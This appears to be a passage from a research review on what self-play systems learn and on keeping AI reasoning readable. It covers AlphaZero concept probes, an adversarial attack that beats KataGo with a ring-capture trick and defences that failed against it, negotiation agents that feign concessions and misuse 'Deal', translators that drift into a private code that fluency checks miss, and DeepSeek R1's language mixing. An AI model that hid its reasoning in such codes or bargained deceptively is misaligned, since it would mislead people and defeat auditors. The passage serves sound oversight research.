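The clearest example of an unfamiliar method in Go comes from joseki, the standard corner sequences that players learn. One joseki begins when a player places a stone on the 3-3 point, the third line from both edges, inside a corner that the opponent has started to claim. After 47 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's most frequent joseki was a version of this invasion that human professionals also use. It later found a variation that professionals did not know, and came to prefer it.

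In several chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage in position, without winning anything back soon. Beginners learn to count pieces by value, with a rook worth about five pawns and a knight or bishop about three, and conventional chess programs had similar values built into their evaluations. Sacrifice is an old idea in chess, but AlphaZero traded pieces unusually readily for advantages that a fixed count would miss.

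Human players already knew much of what the programs found. AlphaGo Zero discovered common professional joseki on its own, as well as standard ideas about territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, much like a human beginner. AlphaZero found the common human chess openings and played them often. In shogi, it frequently used one of the two most popular human openings but rarely used the other.

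AlphaGo Zero learned some ideas in a quite different order from people. One of the first things people learn in Go is the ladder, a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, sometimes right across the board. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training, after more sophisticated ideas.

### Looking for human concepts inside AlphaZero

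A program's moves don't show whether it uses anything like the ideas people would use to explain them. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for those ideas in AlphaZero's network (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021).

The researchers used linear probes. To test for king safety, for example, they scored many positions with a formula like those in conventional chess programs. They then recorded the numbers inside one layer of AlphaZero's network for each position and looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that reproduced the score. If the weighted sum also reproduced the scores of new positions, the layer contained information about king safety in a simple form. They repeated this for each concept, at each layer and at many stages of training, using positions from about 100,000 human games, as The Decoder's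 *AlphaZero learns human concepts* reported.

Probes recovered many human concepts from AlphaZero's inner layers, often more accurately than from the board description it receives as input, so the network was computing something relevant and not just passing on its input. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the best predictor was material, the value of the pieces on each side. King safety and mobility, the freedom of the pieces to move, became important only relatively late. A second training run developed very similarly, though AlphaZero's openings did not follow the historical path of human play.

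This is encouraging for anyone hoping to understand systems that learn without human examples, because nothing in the training rewarded human-like concepts. But McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation. A layer can contain information about king safety that the program doesn't use when it chooses a move. The probes also recovered the concepts incompletely, and they can find only concepts that someone thought to look for.

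Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They started from the network's internal numbers without deciding in advance what to look for.

The researchers used AlphaZero's training history to collect complex positions, where later versions of the program chose different moves from earlier ones. They searched the network's activity on these positions for directions that distinguished the moves it chose from the alternatives it rejected. Such a direction might represent a useful concept or just noise, so they applied two filters. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on a few positions that expressed it and checking whether that version then played more like the finished program. They tested whether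 it was novel by comparing the internal patterns from AlphaZero's games with those from human games, and kept concepts that the human games captured poorly.

In a study, four of the world's top grandmasters first solved, without help, puzzles built from these positions. They then saw AlphaZero's moves for some of the positions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, so very strong players could learn at least some of what AlphaZero had learned alone.

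Four people are too few to show how often such teaching would work. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the study's preprint, also notes that the method found only a subset of the possible concepts and that a single plan may involve several. Grandmasters' aims also differ from AlphaZero's. AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions assuming that both sides play perfectly, while a person may prefer a move that is hard for a human opponent to answer.

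The researchers note that passing on a new concept requires people and the AI system to share a language. AlphaZero shared no language with the grandmasters, so they got positions and moves and had to work out the ideas for themselves. Recovering a small part of what the program had learned took a research project and some of the best players in the world. An auditor who needs to check a particular decision before it takes effect could not use this method.

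### Strong programs that lose to weak play

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that even a program this much stronger than any person needs checking. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns through self-play much as AlphaZero does.

Researchers trained an adversary only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could submit positions to KataGo's network and see the outputs, but it had no access to the network's weights. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. The adversary did not play Go well, and ordinary amateurs could beat it.

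The adversary's main method was to get KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surround and capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed just one move before the capture. More search helped, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

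A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. He then played without computer help and won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions that contained the trick. KataGo then defended well against the original adversary, but after more training the adversary won 47% of games again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

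| Defence | What a newly trained adversary achieved |
|---|---|
| More self-play from positions that contain the trick | 91% wins with a different trick, and 56% with a new ring attack against a later KataGo that searched 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine alternating rounds of training an adversary and then KataGo against it | 81% wins with a ring attack, for less than 5% of the defender's computing power |
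| A different network architecture, the vision transformer | The ring attack still worked |

As of June 2024, none of the three defences had held. Since changing the architecture didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that always faces an opponent with its own habits may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistakes. A self-improving language model that learns from its own solutions could develop a similar weakness, although the Go results don't show that it will.

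A record of wins shows how a system does against the opponents it has met. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning didn't reveal the weakness either. The researchers found parts of the network that responded differently to rings, but they knew where to look because the adversary had already found the problem.

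If KataGo had written down why it considered a ring safe, an amateur might well have seen the mistake, because people find this danger easy to learn. But someone reading its reasoning in ordinary games might never have come across such a ring. Auditors would still need to search for the situations that cause errors, although readable reasoning makes those errors easier to recognise.

### How far the comparison reaches

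The strongest reason for caution in applying these results to language models is that board games have exact rules and a perfect score. When AlphaGo Zero's search looked ahead, it knew exactly which position each move would produce, and the rules determined who had won each finished game. Even so, its developers had to choose the scoring rule with some care. They trained it under Tromp-Taylor scoring, a formal rule, because the scores that people use are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries. Mathematics and programming offer checks that are nearly as good, but no such rule exists for medical advice or for deciding which experiment to run next.

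The games also provide little evidence of how much capability a language constraint takes away, because none of these programs reasoned in words. DeepMind compared learning from human moves with learning from results, and a language model can learn from results while still writing its steps in English. The 100 wins in a row therefore don't measure the effect of requiring a model to reason in English. No language model has had an equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's random start, either. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason without human demonstrations, began with a network trained on human text.

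A strategy is opaque when people can read each step but can't see why the plan works, whereas reasoning is opaque when they can't read the steps at all. Mathematicians can check a new proof line by line even if its strategy is strange.

AlphaZero's play can be partly audited. Silver and colleagues published a picture of its search at move 30 of a game against Stockfish, with snapshots after 100 simulations and at intervals up to a million. It shows the lines the program examined most, in ordinary chess notation, so a chess player can follow how the search considered pushing one pawn to c6 and eventually settled on pushing another to d5. This record is faithful in a way that a chain of thought may not be, because the program picks its move directly from how often the search visited each option. But the record gives only a number for how good each position is, and the reasons behind that number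 are somewhere in the network.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from its search, the part people can read. When its network played its most probable move without search, it had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the first AlphaGo to beat a professional. With search, its rating was 5,185. The program needed many intermediate steps to play at its best, as Merrill and Sabharwal's results would suggest for hard serial problems. Those steps happened to be Go moves, so even its strangest ideas could be read in standard Go notation.

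This gives some reason to hope that language models can use unfamiliar strategies without needing an unfamiliar language. But the rules of Go fix what each move means, and training can't change that, whereas a model rewarded only for results can come to use words with different meanings. Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language, is a closer test because a program has to use words as its human partners do.

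## Self-play agents held close to human play and human language

In a two-player game such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent beats on average, which is why AlphaZero could learn without human games. But a word is useful only if the listener understands it in the same sense. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that an agent that learned to communicate by self-play alone would almost certainly not arrive at English, and would do badly with an English-speaking partner.

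Several groups have therefore trained self-play agents under a constraint that keeps them close to human words or moves. They also tested unconstrained agents on the same tasks, so their results show fairly directly how much the constraint reduces capability.

### Negotiating in English

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook to haggle. Two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and the two must agree in a written chat on who gets what. If they fail, both score zero.

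The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then let it practise against another agent and rewarded it for the points it won. When they updated both agents during this practice, the messages moved away from human language, a problem known as language drift. One would expect this when the reward depends only on points.

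They countered it in two ways. They kept the partner fixed as the original imitation model, so the learning agent had to keep writing messages that a model of human negotiators could handle. They also made one update on the human dialogues after every four updates on reward. With both methods in place, the agent's perplexity on human messages, which measures how badly it predicts them, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

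Lewis and colleagues mention the drift briefly, to explain why they kept one agent fixed, and they carried on with the training. The finished agents then negotiated with people, few of whom seemed to realise they were dealing with a machine. The researchers don't describe shutting the agents down in alarm because they had invented a secret language, as a popular version of the story claims.

The agent trained on reward kept its English but evidently became too specialised in beating the fixed imitation model. Training raised its average score against that model from 5.4 points to 7.1, but its score against people fell slightly, from 4.7 to 4.3. The agent had learned to repeat its demands until the other side gave way. This worked on the imitation model, but people often preferred no deal to a bad one. They reached agreement with the reward-trained agent in 67% of negotiations, compared with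 77% for the imitation model. When the agent also simulated the rest of the conversation before each message, it scored 8.3 against the imitation model but only 4.6 against people, who agreed to a deal 57% of the time.

The agents could still deceive in fluent English. Some asked for an item that was worth nothing to them and later gave it up as if it were a concession, although nobody had programmed them to do this. To spot the trick, a reader would need to see how much each item was worth to the agent as well as the chat. The agents also tended to open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to do this to get their offers accepted, because such phrases usually came just before the end of the human dialogues. A check on grammar or vocabulary wouldn't catch this small change in how the phrases were used.

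### Drift measured word by word

Drift is hard to measure exactly in haggling, which has no correct wording, but translation has reference texts to compare against. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chained two small networks, one that translated French into English and another that translated that English into German. After both had learned ordinary translation, the researchers trained them together and rewarded the first network only for how probable the correct German sentence became. The reward did not require the message between the networks to stay English.

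They measured both ends of the trade with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with a human one:

| Training | Quality of the English message | Quality of the final German |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary translation | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second network learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn, reward for the German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| The same, plus a reward for fluent English | 23.6 | 27.7 |
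| The same, plus rewards for fluent English and for matching a picture | 24.8 | 28.1 |

With no constraint, the German translations improved while the English messages got worse. One message about an old man in a black jacket never mentioned a man and ended with "table" repeated several times, yet the second network still produced "Mann". In another run, the first network wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the reference translation used "child". The second network had learned to translate "punk" into the German for "child", so the code did not hurt the pair's performance. Because this private code is made of English words, a language-consistency reward would miss it.

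The fluency reward came from a separate language model that scored how plausible each message was as English. It fixed much of the grammar, but some swapped words remained because a sentence about a punk on a rock is still fluent English. For the last row of the table, Lee and colleagues added a reward for messages that matched a photograph of the scene, which ties words to what they describe. They found no swapped words in those networks' output.

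Surprisingly, the constraints also improved the German, by 3.6 points in all. Lee and colleagues think they narrowed the search to a more stable set of possible codes. That is plausible, though the extra models also brought in knowledge from their own training data. The picture reward alone raised the German score to 26.2 while the English stayed poor, at 14.2, so at least some of the gain didn't depend on readable messages.

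A single network of the same design and size, trained to translate directly from French to German, scored 30.7, at least 2.6 points higher than translation through English messages. The use of English doesn't explain the whole gap, since passing a sentence between two networks as any string of words probably loses some information. But it is easier for English messages to outperform unconstrained words than to outperform a system that uses no words as an intermediate step.

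### Diplomacy without human examples

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. All players reveal their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, so it is hard to make progress without allies, even though only one player can win. The experiments described here used the "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

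They therefore test whether an agent shares human conventions of play, but not its use of language. If a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of the squares for all players, so seven players with equal numbers of centres would each score about 14.3%.

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then improved it by self-play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, used no human games. Their agent, DORA, started from random play, much like AlphaZero. In a two-player version, France against Austria, it beat leading human players, averaging a score of 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck.

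With seven players, however, one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an older agent that relied on human games, scored only 11%, below an equal share of about 14%. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored just 1.1%, so DORA played well among copies of itself but poorly among agents that played more like humans. When the researchers trained a second DORA from a different random start, a single copy of either one scored between 3% and 8% among six copies of the other.

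The rules of support help explain this. If two allies attack a province, one has to move and the other has to support exactly that move. Either division of roles works, but an agent that always picks one division will fail among players who always pick the other. Self-play gives an agent no reason to settle on the division that people use.

### A penalty for leaving human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added that reason to the agent's planning. Their method, piKL, uses a network that has learned to imitate human players. If τ is that network's distribution over moves and π is the agent's, the agent maximises

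u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ),

where u is its expected score in the game and λ sets the price of departing from human habits, as β did in the language-model formula. To find a good π, the agent simulates the current turn many times over. In each round it chooses a move a with a probability proportional to

exp{ [Q(a) + λ log τ(a)] / (κ + λ) }.

Q(a) is the average score that a would have earned against the other players' simulated choices so far, and κ shrinks over the rounds. Once κ is close to zero, the expression becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), which has the same form as the KL optimum for language models. Here too, the lower λ is, the smaller the gain in score needed for the agent to depart from a customary move.

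At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that network. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders. At λ = 0.001, piKL scored about 5% higher than planning without the penalty and was about 6% more accurate, so a mild pull towards human play made the agent stronger among human-like players. Its lead was smaller in a more varied pool of eight agents, where it scored 32.9% and a similar agent without the penalty scored 31.3%.

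Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty only while the agent planned its moves. Bakhtin and colleagues later also applied it during self-play training and called the result Diplodocus. Their human reference stayed fixed throughout training, whereas DeepSeek-AI replaced its reference every 400 steps. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, a 2022 paper on the card game Hanabi, also keeps the human reference fixed, to stop the agent from drifting away from human conventions.

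Diplodocus assumes the other players stick to human habits to varying degrees, with λ, the weight of the penalty for departing from human play, ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1. For its own moves after the first turn, it uses 0.0001. At that weight, an advantage of a thousandth of a point multiplies a move's odds by about 22,000, so the penalty hardly restrains the agent's final choice. Human play mainly helps the agent predict what the other players will do.

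### The tournament

The researchers recruited 62 people, from beginners to experts, through Diplomacy mailing lists and a website for the game. They ran 200 games, each with six people and one of four agents. Every agent played 50 games. The players knew that one of the seven was a machine but not which one. To discourage collusion, the researchers paid players by the hour rather than by results.

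Besides DORA and two versions of Diplodocus, they entered BRBot, which had learned the best reply to an imitation of human play. They also ran a larger comparison among agents only, with two that had started from human-trained networks but had no penalty during training:

| Agent | Link to human play | Score among other agents | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starts from human-trained networks | 15% | not tested |
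| DNVI-NPU | The same, and self-play considers only moves that the human-trained network proposes | 20% | not tested |
| BRBot | Learns the best reply to imitated people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | KL penalty, with a lower minimum λ in training | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty, with a higher minimum λ in training | 28% | 27% |

Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, Diplodocus-High had the highest Elo rating, Diplodocus-Low had the third highest, and DORA came 32nd. Three expert players judged the games without knowing which agent was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and a version as the one they would most like to work with.

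Each agent's score in games with people has a standard error of 3 or 4 points. As Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, this is too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much more reliable, at nearly three standard errors.

The comparison among agents also bears on how to keep language models readable. Starting from human examples, as DeepSeek-AI's cold start does, helped DNVI very little once self-play began. Some of the gap between DNVI and Diplodocus could come from their different planning methods, so the researchers also compared them using the same one. DNVI and DORA moved steadily away from human play during training, while Diplodocus-High improved its score and continued to predict human moves well. In this game at least, starting from human examples did not keep agents close to human play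 the way a constraint throughout training did.

### An instruction in words as the prior

Diplodocus needed a large dataset of human games. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) instead used a written instruction and a language model's interpretation of it.

Their first test was a toy game. Alice can see which of five balls are worth a point, and Bob can't. She says a number, and he either picks up a ball or ends the game. Any code they share works equally well, and ordinary training produced perfect codes that no person would guess. The researchers then told Bob to select the same number as his partner, and used GPT-J, the model that learned addition in STaR, to turn this instruction into a mild preference. In all ten runs, the pair arrived at the obvious code, in which Bob takes the ball Alice names and ends the game when she repeats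 a number. The preference didn't reduce their reward, because it only affected which of several equally rewarded strategies they learned.

Hanabi is much harder. Two partners try to play cards of five colours, each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each can see the other's cards but not their own, and can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number. A hint can mean "play this" or "keep this", so experienced players agree on a convention, such as colour for cards to play and number for cards to keep, though the reverse works equally well.

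Hu and Sadigh wrote an instruction for each convention. For every combination of the partner's last action and a possible reply, they asked GPT-3.5 whether the agent should make that reply. They turned the yes and no answers into a probability distribution p over actions, and trained the agent to choose the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + λ log p(a),

where Q(a) is now the agent's learned estimate of the future score. The language model could not have played the game well itself, and it saw neither the cards nor the rules. It only nudged the agent towards one convention, while the agent learned from the score how to play.

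The constraint barely lowered scores when the agents played with copies of themselves. The agent without an instruction averaged 23.96 points, the one with the colour instruction 23.78 and the one with the number instruction 23.92. With a second training method, the scores were 24.25 without an instruction, 24.25 for colour and 24.10 for number. Agents from separate training runs also cooperated well. With the first method, they scored about 23.8 with or without an instruction.

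With people the results were very different. Ten participants each played with the plain agent, with one instructed agent whose instruction they hadn't seen, and with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction:

| Partner | Average score with people | Games lost by running out of lives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
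| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

The plain agent did very well with other agents and badly with people, so a high score with other agents is weak evidence of how well a person can work with an agent. Training on an instruction didn't help on its own. That agent scored 7.8 against the plain agent's 9.8, and with standard errors above 3 points the two are hard to tell apart. Scores rose when people could read the rule their partner was following.

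A written summary of the plain agent's habits might also have helped people, and it would have been useful to test this. The summary would have been harder to write, because the plain agent used colours and numbers interchangeably to mark playable cards. An instruction is also useful to people only if it matches how the agent actually plays. Hu and Sadigh checked the match by recording 1,000 games and counting which kind of hint led to which action. The instructed agents did rely much more on the hints named in their instructions.

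Adding the same prior to a plain agent after training lowered its score and barely improved its cooperation with the instructed agents. For this kind of agent, the constraint had to be present while the strategy was forming. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) uses language models themselves as Hanabi players.

### When a human prior costs strength

In a two-player contest where only winning counts, a permanent pull towards human play can eventually only hold an agent back. Jacob and colleagues proved that, in such a game, a player using the strategies piKL finds could gain at most an amount proportional to λ by switching to another strategy. They also proved that the distance from human play, measured by the KL divergence, is at most proportional to 1/λ. Halving λ therefore halves the limit on the possible gain from switching but doubles the limit on the distance from human play.

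But an agent that starts from pure imitation can become both stronger and more humanlike. Jacob and colleagues took a chess network that predicted 53.2% of the moves of players rated around 1900 and added a search that still favoured human moves. Accuracy rose to 54.3%, and fell to 52.4% only when they weakened that preference further. In Go, the same method raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. With suitable settings, the search won more than 85% of games against the network alone. Good players look ahead, so a program that looks ahead a little resembles them more than one that only copies their moves. Strength and human style start to conflict only at a higher level of play than any of these imitation networks had reached.

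A human prior makes an agent stronger when its score depends on human partners, because an agent that can't predict people or make itself understood will lose points even if its plans are good. A language model solving a mathematics problem has no such partner. A program checks the answer, and only the model itself has to understand the working, a few tokens later. Training changes how the model reads as well as how it writes, which makes this set-up uncomfortably similar to those in which both negotiating agents drifted from English and a pair of translators agreed on "punk".

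The Facebook team's remedy, a partner that doesn't change, might be adapted to a model's reasoning. Developers could give the reasoning to a second model with fixed weights, and reward the first only if the second can finish the problem from it. Reasoning in a private code would then go unrewarded, unless the fixed model could also interpret it.

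## Training experiments that add or remove a language constraint

Training a language model on results alone tests whether it keeps reasoning in human language when nothing requires it to. DeepSeek-AI ran the best-known such experiment with R1-Zero. It then built R1, using several methods at once to make the reasoning readable. Other researchers have since added or removed single constraints on smaller models, and their findings roughly indicate how much each constraint reduces capability.

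### R1-Zero and the reward for results

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter network trained to continue text, most of it Chinese or English. *DeepSeek-R1* describes RLVR training in which a program checked the model's answers and whether its reasoning was between the required markers. DeepSeek-AI placed no constraints on the content of the reasoning, to see how it would develop.

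The training method, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question. The model writes 16 responses, which earn rewards r₁ to r₁₆, and each response gets an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If 4 of the 16 responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole response, so if the right responses happen to contain more Chinese words than the wrong ones, training makes those words more probable too.

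Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became much more common after step 8,000. In one response, the model stopped halfway through an equation, wrote "an aha moment" and started the problem again.

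So training on results alone strengthened a habit that people can easily recognise. The model probably picked up this habit from its earlier training data. DeepSeek-AI notes that the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning, and that some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could then reinforce the useful patterns among those the model could already produce.

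The reasoning was still hard to read. DeepSeek-AI attributes R1-Zero's language mixing to the English and Chinese in its initial training. The summary after the reasoning contained only the final answer, so readers who couldn't follow the reasoning had no other explanation of the answer.

### Making R1 readable

DeepSeek-AI made the cold-start examples for R1 from R1-Zero's reasoning. It sampled solutions to thousands of problems and kept those that had a correct answer and a readable format and didn't mix languages. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote more of them in the same style and translated the reasoning into the language of the question, and people checked the results. For a later stage of training, the company collected about 600,000 more reasoning samples, filtering out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs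 or blocks of code.

DeepSeek-AI says it rewrote the reasoning text mainly to improve the product, because users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like a person thinking. R1 often writes "I", where R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. The company warns that this style, which its engineers introduced, may lead users to trust the model more than they should. This is a drawback for auditing, because the rewriting made the text easier to read without ensuring that it described more faithfully how the model reached its answers.

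DeepSeek-AI also tested the model at each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high schools, GPQA Diamond a set of doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench a programming test:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| Base model after the cold start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
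| After further training on selected examples | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

R1-Zero still scored 9.3 points higher than the finished R1 on the Chinese olympiad and 4.3 points higher on the science questions, though R1 did better on AIME and in programming. R1-Zero's leads can't be attributed to R1's readable reasoning, because too much else differed between the two models. R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 processor-hours and R1's about 41,000. From step 8,200 of its training, R1-Zero could also write up to 65,536 tokens per response, and its performance jumped at that point. The limit in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning was 32,768.

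The large drop after the cold start may also have a cause other than the language constraint. DeepSeek-AI attributes it to the small number of examples. The base model had seen only a few thousand readable examples by then and had done no reinforcement learning. Most of the loss on AIME disappeared once reinforcement learning began.

### The language reward on its own

To isolate the effect of the language-consistency reward, DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. This seven-billion-parameter model had already learned from the same cold-start examples as R1. Its language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were comparable and coding scores were slightly lower.

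GRPO's formula may help explain why the constraint reduced capability so little. Suppose all 16 attempts at an easy English problem are right, but one contains 5% Chinese words. Its reward is only 0.05 below the others, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the attempt's advantage is −3.9. A single wrong answer among 15 right ones would get the same advantage. On a hard problem that half the attempts get wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the same Chinese words lower the advantage by only about 0.1, while a right answer raises it by 2.

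The language reward is therefore strongest on problems the model can already solve, where mixing languages helps little. On those problems, the model can learn to stick to one language without getting fewer answers right. On hard problems the language reward is much weaker, and mixing would still increase the expected total reward if writing 5% of the words in Chinese raised the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. Since the language reward did keep the 7B model's language stable, mixing probably wasn't helping that model very much.

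The test on one small model shows that the reward works and that the loss of capability can be small. The loss might be larger in a model of R1's size, with nearly 100 times as many parameters, or in much longer training, where the model might find more uses for mixing languages. Because the reward only counts words, the test also doesn't measure how much capability would be lost by making the reasoning easier to follow.

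### When mixing languages helps

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether mixing languages is useful at all. Xie, Gao and colleagues concluded in *Logic-RL* that it makes reasoning worse. They trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles, in which the solver uses characters' statements about each other to work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. Average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%. The researchers also found that responses containing foreign words generally scored lower than responses without them.

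But this comparison can't show that the foreign words caused the errors. The model may write them more often when a puzzle is hard or its reasoning has already gone wrong. Xie and colleagues give much the same explanation for "recheck", which also went with lower scores and which they take as a sign of uncertainty. Their results for individual words are also fragile. Responses with "re-evaluate" scored much higher than average and responses with "reevaluate" scored lower, though the unhyphenated form was rare. Chinese words also became more common in the model's English responses during the training that made it much better at the puzzles.

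In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), Li, Xin and colleagues tested QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on Chinese and English versions of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500. The model switched languages in 77.4% of its responses to the Chinese versions, about seven times per problem on average, and in 0.6% of its responses to the English versions.

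The researchers then blocked every English word while the model answered the Chinese versions, but allowed mathematical notation. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems in 500, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0017). But on fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, the same restriction raised accuracy.

These results make sense if mixing languages helps when it moves a model towards the language it reasons better in. QwQ's switches on MATH500 were overwhelmingly from Chinese to English, which Li and colleagues consider its dominant language for reasoning. On the entrance exam questions, which would mostly have appeared in Chinese in its training data, the model did better in Chinese but still switched to English. Xie and colleagues' model worked on puzzles in English, so using foreign words may have moved it away from its stronger language, but this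 is a guess because neither study compared the two models on the same task.

Many of the switches were harmless and some were sensible. In one Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, the model used the English word "undefined", which is less ambiguous than either of the usual Chinese expressions and takes one token instead of two. It also used English for technical terms, such as the name of a trigonometric identity. When it got stuck, it sometimes changed language altogether, but often still failed to solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points.

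They also looked for the stage of training at which language mixing appears. The Qwen base model that QwQ came from switched languages on 14.8% of the Chinese problems. The figure was 8.8% after training on human-written answers and human preferences, and 77.4% in QwQ-32B-Preview, after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In another model, mixing grew steadily over successive training steps. Within each group of attempts at the same problem, that model's mixed-language responses also tended to beat its single-language ones. This is better evidence than Xie and colleagues' comparison because the problem is held constant, and GRPO would reinforce mixing under these conditions.

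Li and colleagues found that R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%. This contradicts DeepSeek-AI's account, since only R1 was trained with a language reward. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is their method of generating text, which always took the most probable token. DeepSeek-AI avoids this method for long reasoning because it causes more repetition and makes results vary widely between versions of a model. The measured rate of mixing may therefore depend on how researchers sample a model's text.

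The 5.6-point loss is probably larger than a ban on mixing has to cause. QwQ had learned to use two languages, and the researchers blocked one only while it was answering. A model trained under the ban could have learned to express itself in Chinese from the start. Hu and Sadigh found something similar in Hanabi, where a preference for one convention worked during training but lowered scores when they added it to a finished agent.

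A ban on mixing languages also does little for auditing. Only about 4% of the tokens in QwQ's responses to the Chinese problems were in another language, and a bilingual reader or a bilingual language model used as a monitor could follow such text. If mixing helps on some tasks, it makes more sense to let the model mix languages and then translate its reasoning for anyone who needs it in one language.

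### Forcing a weaker language

Many users would like to read a model's reasoning in their own language, and this can be much more expensive. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Shafique and Marchisio gave several models mathematics problems in eight languages and told them to reason and answer in the language of the question. The problems came in four levels of difficulty. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the step from school problems to problems at high-school and university level had a strange effect:

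| Language | Reasoning in the requested language, easier → harder | Accuracy, easier → harder |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 47.5% → 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 4.5% → 35.7% |

The model did better on the harder problems, apparently because it had stopped reasoning in Swahili as instructed. Shafique and Marchisio think it switched to its dominant language. The same happened with Telugu, but when told to reason in Chinese or Russian, the model mostly did so at every level. The two levels contain different problems, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show exactly how much reasoning in Swahili lowers accuracy. But harder problems should lower the score, and an eightfold rise is hard to explain unless reasoning in Swahili had been making the model less accurate.

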